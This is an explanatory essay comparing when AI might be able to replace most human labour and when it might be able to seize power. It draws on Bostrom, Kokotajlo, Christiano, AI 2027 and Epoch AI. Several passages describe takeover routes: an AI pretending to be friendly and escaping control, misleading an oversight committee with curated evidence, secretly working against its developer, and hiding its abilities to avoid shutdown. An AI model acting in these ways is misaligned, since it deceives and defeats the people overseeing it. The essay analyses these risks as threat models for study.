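# Will AI be able to replace human labour across the economy before or after it is able to seize power suddenly?

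## The two capabilities and what it means for one to come first

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) commonly describe two ways in which humanity could lose control of its future. In one, AI gradually takes over the work that gives people their influence, and they lose that influence as a result. In the other, AI systems seize power abruptly. The first requires AI that can do most paid work in place of people, and the second requires AI that can overpower humanity. AI does not yet have either ability. If AI can already overpower humanity by the time it can replace most workers, a takeover might interrupt the gradual loss of influence long before it was complete.

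### The slow and the sudden catastrophe

**Gradual disempowerment** is the loss of human influence through the step-by-step replacement of people in the economy, culture and government, without a coordinated seizure of power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how those who predict this expect it to happen. Firms replace their workers with AI and later hand over economic decisions too. AI-generated material floods the culture. Governments that run on AI stay effective while democratic participation declines, and institutions slowly cease to serve human interests. Jedlička doubts that it would go so smoothly, because in these accounts every feedback makes matters worse and organised opposition hardly appears. The objection is fair, but opposition would mostly slow the replacement of people and have much less effect on what AI is able to do.

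A sudden takeover needs **misaligned AI**, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The best-known version comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and it becomes the main contributor to its own improvement until its abilities increase sharply. It then forms a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, allows that several systems, each better than people in a different field, might instead cooperate to seize power. Bales sets aside, as a separate danger, a human faction using AI to seize power.

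The order in which these abilities arrive affects what is worth preparing for now. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts a "silent intelligence explosion", in which extremely advanced AI appears in a world much like today's, with a "turbocharged economy", in which AI makes large numbers of people redundant, and perhaps changes who governs, before the most advanced systems arrive. Institutions would be in very different condition in the two scenarios when they faced the same danger. Forethought suspects that the silent scenario gets too much attention, partly because it is easier to picture.

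### Defining the two capabilities

**Displacement capability** is AI's ability to do most paid work well and cheaply enough that employers could do without human workers, whether or not they yet do. Paid work includes nursing, driving and wiring houses, so an AI that could do all desk work but nothing else might still fall short. AI reaches **cost parity** in a piece of work when running it costs no more than paying a person. Until then, an employer has little reason to switch, however good the AI is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many disagreements among economists come down to whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cost-effectively than people.

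**Realized displacement** is the share of paid work from which employers have actually removed people. It trails displacement capability by a **deployment lag**, the time between AI becoming able to do something and that ability affecting the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) draws a similar line between takeoff, how quickly AI's capabilities improve, and diffusion, how quickly existing capabilities transform the economy.

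**Takeover capability** is the ability of one or more AI systems, if they tried, to seize lasting control from humanity against the defences that exist at the time. The definition includes "if they tried" because an AI with decent goals could have this capability and never use it. Bales makes a related distinction between being able to dominate people and actually doing so. "Lasting" excludes an attack that blacks out a continent for a week and then fails. Destruction alone is also not enough, so an AI that released a plague and then stopped running when the power stations did would not have taken control.

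To survive such a plague, an AI would have to be **self-sufficient**, with enough machinery under its control to maintain and expand itself without any human labour. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposes this as a milestone for forecasters. If every human suddenly died, self-sufficient AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely, because they could run the mines, chip factories, power plants and repair robots they depend on. An AI that meant to kill everyone would need to become self-sufficient first. But Cotra finds it plausible that AI could take over and keep robust control while still relying on people for key physical tasks, much as human conquerors have lived off the labour of those they conquered. If takeover did require self-sufficiency, AI would first have to automate a vast amount of work, including physical work, and the question of which capability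 comes first would be nearly settled by definition.

### Bostrom's routes to power

Bostrom's term **decisive strategic advantage** means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder could be a state, a company or an AI, so the term is wider than takeover capability, which concerns AI systems acting against humanity. Bostrom lists six skills that would matter most to an AI seeking such a lead, and *Superintelligence 8* gives the use of each:

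- improving its own intelligence, from which it can build other skills that it lacks
- strategy, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for escaping human control and winning support
- hacking, for escape and for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, which could yield weapons, surveillance systems or spacecraft
- economic productivity, which could earn the money to pay for a takeover

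Economic productivity is only one of the six entries, included as a source of funds, which an AI might be able to steal instead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar mixture of advantages that powerful AI might bring: new weapons of mass destruction, cyberwarfare that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and automated industry that greatly increases production.

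But Bostrom sets a very high bar. He counts a skill as a "superpower" only when the AI substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that matched the best human hacker would fall far short, since it would face all the other hackers and all the defenders, along with whatever AI they use. So the list shows that a takeover need not run through the labour market, but not that the other routes are shorter. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suspected that they were not. In the discussion beneath Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another guide in the series, he wrote that AI looks better suited to productive activity than to war. He thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to begin stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted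 the more basic assumption that greater intelligence brings power. He suggested that a superintelligent machine might stand to people as an elephant stands to a mouse, with a far larger brain but no dominion over them.

Of the items on Bostrom's list, self-improvement could do most to change which capability comes first. **AI research automation** is AI doing the work of the engineers and scientists who build AI. If it went far enough, it might produce a **software-only intelligence explosion**, rapid and self-reinforcing AI progress from better algorithms alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. A company could then have systems far beyond human ability while electricians, nurses and most office staff were still doing their jobs.

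### A moving threshold and a sliding scale

The level of skill AI would need to take over depends on who is defending. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies this idea to rival AI projects. AI much more capable than today's best might well dominate a world that had nothing better than today's AI, yet fail against competitors only slightly behind it. The same applies to a conflict between AI and humanity, provided that the defenders' own AI stays loyal. If capabilities rise in small steps and spread quickly, the defences improve and the level needed to take over rises too, whereas a sudden leap leaves the defences where they were. Christiano similarly wrote in 2014 that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in all-out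 conflict with a completely unprepared world, but that he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

The threshold for takeover can also fall. Bales describes a future in which many AI systems run much of the military and the economy, and hold a great deal of power because people gave it to them. AI doesn't have to seize power that people have already given it, so takeover can come within reach once AI has actually replaced human workers, even if the AI itself gets no better.

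Displacement, for its part, comes in degrees. AI might be able to do 20% of paid work, or 50%, or all of it, and the smaller the share, the likelier it is that AI reaches it before takeover capability. Somebody who says "automation first" with 20% in mind and somebody who says "takeover first" with 100% in mind may not disagree about anything. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the forecast. She distinguishes three grades of automation within a sector:

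- *Adequacy*: machines could produce at least something with no people at all. Farming has not reached it, because without farmers the tractors would just sit there.
- *Parity*: taking away the AI would slow the work more than taking away the people.
- *Supremacy*: taking away the people would speed the work up, as in chess, where a human partner is now deadweight to a computer.

Cotra's upper extreme is AI supremacy in producing AI itself, from chip factories to power plants. She expects that by then every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to. If she is right, the capability to take over arrives no later than complete automation, and the dispute is about the period before that, when AI can do most work but not all of it.

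### Four dates

Much confusion about the order comes from running together four different dates:

1. AI could displace most labour.
2. AI has displaced most labour.
3. AI could take over.
4. AI has taken over.

AI must be able to do each thing before it does it, so date 1 precedes date 2 and date 3 precedes date 4. That leaves six possible orders, which need not be equally likely. People lose most of their work before any AI is able to take over only in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The answer to "which comes first?" depends on which dates are compared. Whether date 1 or date 3 comes first depends on which skills AI acquires, what they cost, and what defences exist at the time. The order of dates 2 and 3 also depends on the deployment lag, since AI could become able to take over after it can do most jobs but before employers have widely adopted it. The order of dates 2 and 4 depends on the AI's own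 decisions too, since a system able to take over might choose to wait.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates some of these gaps, measuring from the point when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His median wait from there is four years for AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and ten years for AI that actually does half of knowledge-work jobs. He concludes that superhuman AI will probably arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. Superhuman intelligence does not by itself mean that an AI could take over, and Alexander estimates that separately. His median wait until people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them is also ten years, the same as for the jobs, though he calls this estimate "hand-wavey". Because he measures every gap forward from the point when AI can do most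 knowledge work, his estimates don't cover an AI that becomes dangerous before then.

His last estimate concerns what forecasters call the **point of no return**, the time after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. It may come before anything visible happens. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* gives the example of a superhuman AI that is still confined to a laboratory. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. The point of no return may already have passed in this example, even though everyone still has a job and no AI has seized power.

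People could also fail to notice when AI becomes capable of taking over, and they might argue about it even in hindsight. Two readers of Grace's guide disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world in the first years after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought it could. The other replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

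### Two test cases

Suppose that an AI is brilliant at hacking but cannot run a shop, because it orders the wrong stock, forgets what it learned last week and loses money. Such uneven abilities are plausible. Around the start of 2026, Cotra noted in Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet manage a profitable vending machine, at a time when AI agents were surpassing human experts on one-shot tasks. The hacking AI lacks displacement capability. Whether it has takeover capability depends on the defences it faces and on whether it can turn stolen money and machines into lasting control. If it broke into a power grid, it would then have to govern people who wanted their grid back. That takes strategy or persuasion, and an AI that cannot run a shop over several months may also fail at a long campaign. Still, if it could use its access to acquire those skills, or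 to find human allies who had them, it might take over without ever having been useful in a shop.

Suppose there were a million copies of an AI, each as good as a decent office worker but no good at strategy. They could displace a million people, perhaps several million if they worked around the clock, out of a world workforce of more than three billion. That is far short of displacement capability, partly because there are too few copies. Replacing most workers takes an enormous number of cheap AIs, while a takeover might need only a few very capable ones, even if they were extremely expensive. Even if there were enough copies to do all office work, they could not plan a seizure of power. But they would control payrolls, passwords and permits, so a single AI that was good at strategy and could direct them would start with much of what it needed. Takeover capability can belong to several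 systems together, so the strategist and the copies might have it jointly even if neither had it alone. Without a strategist, people could still find that humans were no longer involved in decisions.

### The preemption argument and three views

The two cases show that either capability could in principle exist without the other. The **preemption argument** is that, in practice, gradual disempowerment will not run its course, because AI able to bring it about could already take over suddenly. The argument concerns misaligned AI, since well-aligned systems would not use their ability to take over. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the related point that if AI is egregiously misaligned, gradual disempowerment becomes the familiar risk of power-seeking AI, so it is most distinctive as a risk when AI is only somewhat misaligned.

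There are three main views about the order. The first is that AI will be able to seize power before it can replace human labour across the economy, because it may acquire the few skills that matter for seizing power before it can do every kind of work cheaply. The second is that broad automation will come first, so an AI able to take over would appear, if at all, in a world that AI had already transformed and perhaps made more wary. The third is that the order matters less than it seems, because people can lose control of their future even if no AI is ever able to take it from them by force.

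## The view that takeover capability comes first

Much of the case for this view goes back to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay published in December 2020 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI. He was replying to researchers who measured AI progress by its expected effect on world output. Cotra, for instance, had defined transformative AI as software that would make world growth ten times faster if everybody who could profit from it used it. Christiano counted a takeoff as slow if world output doubled in four years before it first doubled in one. Kokotajlo also kept hearing that transformative AI must be at least five years off, because otherwise it would already be adding to growth. He thought people who reasoned this way might notice the danger too late, because it was reasonably likely that the point of no return, after which a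 catastrophe could not be prevented, would pass before growth had noticeably sped up.

Kokotajlo compares when growth speeds up with when the point of no return passes, which is not quite the same as comparing displacement capability with takeover capability. Growth speeds up only once businesses have put AI to work, so it follows realized displacement more closely than displacement capability. The point of no return may pass before any AI can take over. Some of Kokotajlo's arguments concern which skills AI acquires first, but others concern only how long those skills take to have an effect. The latter could hold even if AI were able to replace most workers years before it could seize power.

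### Two effects with separate delays

The argument starts from the claim that faster growth would be a result of AI progress. Kokotajlo considers other possible causes, such as space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, and thinks it unlikely that any of them would transform growth within twenty years. An AI-driven point of no return would be a result of AI progress too. Each has its own timetable:

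- Growth speeds up at the date when AI acquires the economically useful skills, plus the time those skills take to spread through the economy.
- The point of no return comes at the date when AI acquires the dangerous skills, plus the time those take to do irreversible harm.

Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI to become able to replace human labour and able to seize power at about the same time. They have to show that the skills are closely related and that the delays are similar.

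Suppose, for illustration, that AI acquires the skills to transform the economy in 2030, but new factories and rules take six years, so growth picks up in 2036. It acquires the dangerous skills in 2033, but these take only one year to cause harm. People then lose their chance to prevent a catastrophe in 2034, two years before growth picks up, even though AI could replace workers before it could take over. Kokotajlo describes a similar future, in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. In that future, AI research has raced ahead while robots and self-driving cars from several years earlier are still reaching the market.

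Kokotajlo writes that variance and uncertainty are on his side. They do support him against anyone who expects the point of no return to coincide with the speedup in growth. But uncertainty alone gives no reason to put the point of no return first, and he accepts that it could come years after growth speeds up. To argue that it comes first, he lists ways it could come early, only one of which has to work.

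### Routes to an early point of no return

An AI might take political or military control outright. Kokotajlo suggests that the skills for politics or war may turn out easier to develop than the skills for speeding up a whole economy, since AI has surprised people before by mastering supposedly hard things before supposedly easy ones. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction, though it would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Conquest can also be quick, as when Hernán Cortés took Mexico in two years. Of all the routes, this one is the most relevant to which capability comes first, because it concerns what AI can do and how much it costs. It is also conjecture, since Kokotajlo introduces each step with "maybe" and had no measurements of how good AI was at politics or war.

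The AI might not have to govern anyone at first. Kokotajlo argues that if it can neutralise the people who would oppose it, delay works to its advantage. If the method its developers used to make it safe has failed, the AI has to persuade the authorities that the method worked and that the people calling for more safeguards are paranoid. Respected people would presumably be arguing this already, so the AI would only have to support them. Rival misaligned AIs would not necessarily prevent this, because they would all gain from sidelining the same critics, and European empires conquered other peoples while fighting one another. Even an AI with no goals of its own could have this effect if a company that dismissed the danger used its latest models to win the argument.

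When Kokotajlo wrote, the opposition was, in his words, "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". Governments have since set up institutes to test AI, so an AI would now have to persuade more people, some of whom have privileged access to the evidence. Winning an argument about safety would also not give the AI takeover capability, though it would give the AI or its successor time in which it could acquire that capability. The same would be true if AI persuasion tools damaged public reasoning. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* describes how such tools could harden people into ideological factions that refuse to take the risk from AI seriously.

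In a cold war between great powers, states might hoard AI, keeping most of the world's best research off the market. The economy would then grow much more slowly than it could, and growth figures would understate AI's ability to do people's jobs. A government might own systems that could replace most of its workforce but reserve them for its army and laboratories. Hoarding can therefore delay actual displacement, but it is no reason to think that takeover capability arrives before displacement capability.

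In Kokotajlo's other main scenario, AI speeds up research and development, and the results speed it up again, so better tools may appear faster than anyone can turn the old ones into products. By the time one generation has pushed world growth above its usual 3% a year, several later generations would exist, and at least one of them might be able to bring on a point of no return very quickly. Takeover capability could then come first even if seizing power is no easier than ordinary work, because the systems doing the research would be far ahead of the systems on sale.

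He also points out that causing a catastrophe may be easier than speeding up the world economy. By his count, dozens of actors could already do the former and none could do the latter. This is a fair point about risk in general, but it is relevant to takeover only if an AI could survive the disaster and rebuild, or could blackmail people by threatening to cause one.

One objection is that AI has many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so some useful applications should come first. Kokotajlo replies in a second version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. To speed up growth, he says, AI would have to automate an unusually large share of the tasks that people do, say 30%. It doesn't seem crazy to him that AI able to do that much could also make at least one point of no return possible. If so, the danger would arrive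 well before AI could do most paid work. But he chose the 30% for illustration, and the conclusion depends heavily on which tasks it includes. AI that automated 30% of tasks by handling invoices, deliveries and customer calls might still be far from able to cause a point of no return by any of his routes, while AI that handled software, security and research would be much closer. Kokotajlo does accept that the market value of the leading AI companies would be a significantly better guide than world output.

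### The fork argument

Kokotajlo condenses the case into a fork, which he presents as a sketch. Either the strategically relevant skills arrive together or they don't.

If AI gains both abilities at the same time, it goes from being unable to do anything important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply. Kokotajlo expects economic growth to pick up shortly after the point of no return in this scenario, too late to be a useful warning. He says counting nanobots would be just as useful.

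If AI gains these skills at different times, the ones that speed up the economy could come before or after the dangerous ones, so growth is again a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. Kokotajlo imagines a government that requisitions the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AI. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects, and better at poetry, science and predicting what people will do. Running it costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so few employers could afford it. But it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and its effects on the economy take years to appear.

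The first branch has a gap, because skills could arrive together but slowly. If all of AI's abilities rose in step over ten or fifteen years, employers would begin by automating the easy jobs, and economic growth would pick up while AI was still too weak to overpower anyone. That is close to what Christiano means by a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo allows for this to some extent, since he writes only that a fast takeoff is "more likely" if the skills come together. His second branch leaves open whether the economic skills come first. The fork is therefore a good argument against relying on growth as a warning, but it gives much less support to the claim that takeover capability comes first, for which he needs the routes.

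### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. On a graph of world output over ten thousand years, 1700 looks like a continuation of the trend since antiquity. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and world growth accelerated markedly around 1850. Yet by 1700, as he tells it, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held forts and harbours along the coasts of Africa and Asia. It was fairly clear by then whose values and culture would come to dominate the world, which nobody could have known in the year 1000, and other peoples could do little to change it. Christiano had described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo answered that events comparable to the colonial conquests should then come before growth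 noticeably accelerates.

He warns against relying heavily on this comparison. It is unclear what in the history of the empires would correspond to a failure of AI alignment. The comparison might also fit the internet better. Computers and networks would then correspond to ships and AI to the steam engine, and technology companies would already have carried out the early conquest. He concludes only that a point of no return before growth speeds up would not be entirely out of line with history.

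The dates support this argument less than they seem to. Much of the conquest came later. The British East India Company took over Bengal after 1757, and European states divided up most of Africa after 1880, when they had factories and industrial weapons. Growth had also begun to rise before 1700. In the statistics of the Maddison Project, which compiles long-run economic data, Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. World population grew about twice as fast after 1500 as in the five centuries before, though those estimates are much less reliable. An observer with good figures for the leading country might have noticed the change. Kokotajlo replied that he had picked 1700 as the moment when the change first became visible, and that the point of no return had already passed by then. But he conceded that the case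 supported him less than he had thought.

A simpler problem is that world growth took off only once, and all earlier conquerors, including Alexander and Genghis Khan, had succeeded without it. Kokotajlo needs a case in which one technology gives its owners power first and wealth later, but the ships that carried the conquerors he cites were a different technology from the engines that drove the later growth.

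The conquests may be better evidence of how large an advantage a conqueror needs. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three from the early sixteenth century. Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Each began with a tiny fraction of his opponents' numbers and a technological lead that Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, considers real but modest. He credits the rest of their success to diplomatic and strategic cunning, which the Spaniards and Portuguese had learned from earlier conquests.

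One objection is that the Spaniards did not defeat the Aztecs alone. About a thousand of them besieged the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, alongside between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Kokotajlo treats this as part of his case. He pictures humans with AI advisers defeating other humans, with the advisers ending up as the real rulers. But an AI that followed Cortés's example would need more than good hacking or good weapons. It would also have to find factions willing to join it and keep them on its side for years.

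Critics also pointed to disease. Smallpox and other infections from Europe devastated the Americas during the conquest, and on one view they were the main reason the conquerors won. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that even after losing 90% of their strength, the Aztecs and Incas would have been far stronger than the invaders on paper. Neither reply is decisive, because Afonso took trading ports rather than whole civilisations, and a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may also lose its chain of command, which would leave it with much less than a tenth of its power. For a while Kokotajlo qualified his claim by saying that such takeovers happen in times of chaos and disruption. He dropped this qualification after reading three books by historians, but says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that the reading did not change his overall opinion.

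Cortés and Pizarro both attacked empires that were already divided, and an AI that depended on similar disorder might have to wait for it. Mass unemployment could cause such disorder, in which case AI would already have displaced many workers before the takeover.

### From the 2020 essay to AI 2027

When Kokotajlo later reviewed *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he stood by it and stated its conclusion more strongly. He thought the point of no return would "probably" come before growth accelerated, and that most of the risk from AI lay in scenarios where it did. He reported that he had not persuaded Christiano, who expected growth to accelerate first because AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Christiano argued that companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better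 version existed. This directly answers the route through research tools, and the disagreement then depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast businesses can put each generation to use. Kokotajlo found the point helpful but did not change his mind.

The scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 imagines the first speed winning. An invented American company, OpenBrain, trains its models above all to do AI research, because it wants to stay ahead of China and of its American competitors. By March 2027 it is running 200,000 copies of a system that writes code better than any human, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Its algorithms improve only four times faster as a result, since experiments still need scarce computing power. By September its next system makes a year's worth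 of progress on algorithms every week. The economy follows some way behind:

| Date in *AI 2027* | Inside OpenBrain | In the wider economy |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI speeds up the company's own research | Junior programmers face a job market in turmoil, while people who can manage AI do well |
| March 2027 | AI becomes a superhuman coder, and the company keeps it in-house | Customers have only older models |
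| July 2027 | AI does most of the research | A cheaper model goes on sale that can do much remote work, and firms almost stop hiring new programmers |
| September 2027 | AI surpasses every human AI researcher and secretly works against the company | Startups promise to automate nearly every white-collar profession |
| December 2027 | AI surpasses people at every cognitive task | Output is growing very fast |
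| 2028 | AI controls the company in practice | The public gets the best AI, people lose their jobs, and robot factories multiply |

Several of the 2020 routes reappear in AI 2027. OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself, so most people have no idea how far AI has come. Its research tools improve faster than its products reach customers. The AI neutralises its opponents through office politics, making sure that the committee overseeing it sees reassuring evidence and never sees evidence that would persuade the committee to stop. AI 2027 says superhuman persuasion is hardly necessary, because the plot would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

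The order of events in *AI 2027* is more mixed than the phrase "takeover first" suggests. AI becomes able to do most desk work slightly before it can reliably take over, and most physical work only afterwards, once it has designed the robots. In October 2027 a newspaper reports that OpenBrain's unreleased AI could automate most white-collar jobs. In December the AI could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off. *AI 2027* names that December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Output is already "ballooning" by then, so an economist would have seen the acceleration, but too late for it to help. Most people lose their jobs after the chance to keep control has gone, and the AI does not take over openly until 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives the same sequence, with superintelligence by early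 2028 and most of the economy automated by about 2029.

A scenario can show that an order of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. *AI 2027* compares its task to predicting the course of a third world war. When it was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match people generally, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, from July 2026, credits the scenario with foreseeing the rapid rise of coding agents early that year. Alexander is assessing his own work there, but the agents did arrive. That supports the part of the scenario in which AI becomes useful for research, but it doesn't show whether people would lose control or their jobs first.

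That depends heavily on the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027* says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower. In its scenario, AI goes from superhuman coding to surpassing people at every cognitive task in nine months, which is too little time for most employers to reorganise. At a fifth of the speed, it would take almost four years. Companies could then bring several generations of AI into ordinary use before the most dangerous one existed, much as Christiano expects.

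## The view that broad automation comes first

Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. As Alexander explains the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, anyone able to build a remarkable machine this year could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and the worse one would have been remarkable too. An AI strong enough to overpower humanity should therefore have predecessors that were too weak to do so but strong enough to transform the economy.

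### Weaker AI before stronger AI

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that a weaker version of a technology comes earlier because it is easier to build. The second is that a slightly weaker version of a very powerful AI would have almost as much effect on the world. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise.

He also argues that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier. They could have trained an AI able to transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits for six months. This is a good reason to expect useful AI before dangerous AI, but six months is too short a lead for most employers to replace many workers.

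Christiano turns the argument into a testable prediction by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would take 100%. Christiano told Alexander that he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. Growth is still far below 19%, so the prediction has not yet been settled.

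The test measures how abruptly growth accelerates, which is not quite the same as the order in which the two capabilities arrive. If an AI seized power in the third year of a four-year doubling and built its own factories, Christiano's prediction could still come true. But the world economy could hardly grow by 19% a year, the rate that doubles it in four years, unless AI were already doing a large share of the work, so there would at least have been a great deal of automation before the AI seized power.

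Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that AI could destroy humanity, rejects the second premise. He compares powerful AI to the atomic bomb, which had no slightly weaker predecessor. He also points to human evolution. The steps from monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second produced a species that could build spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could unlock a large ability that had gone unused. He argues that AI companies do select for usefulness, so they would already have made any trivial change that made their product ten times better. Alexander found this convincing enough to give the chimpanzee comparison little weight.

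Christiano's reply works well for the skills that customers pay for. But he also says that features of a technology can change very quickly when nobody is trying to improve them. Customers don't ask for an AI that can deceive its overseers or sustain a conspiracy for months. If those skills are a by-product of training for something else, they could appear abruptly even while AI's usefulness at work rises smoothly.

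Yudkowsky's other objections concern what people would see. Governments can take years to approve a new technology, and he has seriously suggested that self-driving cars might still not be on general sale when AI destroys the world. An AI could also pretend to be weaker than it was if it expected people to switch it off once they knew its real abilities. Either slow approval or concealment would limit how many workers AI actually replaced, and concealment would also hide how much AI was able to do. Christiano could then be right that AI will be able to replace most workers before it can take over, but people would benefit little from the abilities arriving in that order.

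### The economic value of research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect broad automation to come first for different reasons. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published their article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It responded to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all singled out scientific research as a main way for AI to benefit the world. Erdil and Barnett think research contributes less to the economy than people assume and will be harder to automate.

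Erdil and Barnett begin with what has made American workers more productive. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and research by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that. They credit public research with about as much again, because less is spent on it but it benefits more people outside the organisation that does it. Together, the two kinds of research account for 0.4 points, or about 20% of the growth. Around half of the growth came from giving each worker more equipment, and the rest from things like better management, practice and the spread of know-how. Spending is consistent with this, as the United States invests about $5 trillion a year in buildings and equipment and about $1 trillion in private research.

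Erdil and Barnett compare research with labour as a whole. Economists measure the importance of an input by its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%. For labour in the United States this is about 0.6, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly five times the figure for research. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. AI that could do all kinds of work would therefore add far more output than AI confined to research, and people could invest the extra output in more machines and chips. Erdil and Barnett think economic growth might eventually become ten or more times faster than it is today.

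All this concerns where AI would be most valuable, but AI won't necessarily be able to do the most valuable work first. Computers mastered chess, which employs almost nobody, long before any machine could clean a hotel room. The skills an AI would need for a takeover might likewise account for a very small part of the economy.

The same figures also give a reason to use AI on research first while AI is scarce. If labour as a whole matters five times as much to output as research but costs 20 times as much, an extra dollar spent on research adds roughly four times as much output as one spent on ordinary labour. The calculation is crude, partly because research budgets pay for laboratories as well as people. Erdil and Barnett could reply that most of the benefit of research goes to people outside the firm that pays for it, which gives firms less reason to do it. But an AI company can keep a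 better algorithm secret and run it on its own chips the same day, so it captures more of the benefit than most firms do.

### The skills a researcher needs

In a separate argument about the order in which AI acquires skills, Erdil and Barnett say that people tend to identify a job with its most conspicuous task, and so overestimate how much of the job AI can do once it masters that task. Erdil gave the example of travel agents in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Booking flights and hotels takes up only a small part of their time, so an AI that can do it does not replace them. By then Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, another former Epoch AI researcher, had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

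Erdil and Barnett argue that research involves much more than reasoning, which AI does well. They took the 14 tasks that O*NET, a survey of American occupations, lists for medical scientists, and judged which of them a worker could do by reasoning alone, counting language, logic, mathematics and writing code as reasoning. Only six qualified, including writing articles, applying for grants and setting drug dosages. The other eight included handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples, operating laboratory instruments and directing studies. Of the five most important tasks, only one could be done by reasoning alone.

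They then asked a language model, GPT-4.5, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three groups: those that need only reasoning, those that need complicated computer use, and those that somebody must do in person. Much of the work fell outside the first group. These are rough judgements by two authors and a language model, but it would be hard to argue that medical research is mostly reasoning.

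Epoch AI concludes from this that AI will not automate science first. To do all of a scientist's job, an AI system would need to use ordinary software, work with colleagues, stay on course through long projects and handle physical equipment. A system with most of those skills could do many routine jobs. Erdil and Barnett therefore predict several waves of highly visible job loss across many industries before AI fully takes over research.

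Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, however, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, answers that real workplaces are messy even when the work is on a screen, so automating AI research should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. He told Patel that tests of AI on research problems use compact tasks with a clear score, such as repairing a damaged model. A person who did well on them would probably make a good researcher, because they would also have many ordinary abilities that the tests don't measure, but an AI with the same score might lack those abilities. Besiroglu added that AI was bad at judging which lines of work would lead to larger discoveries.

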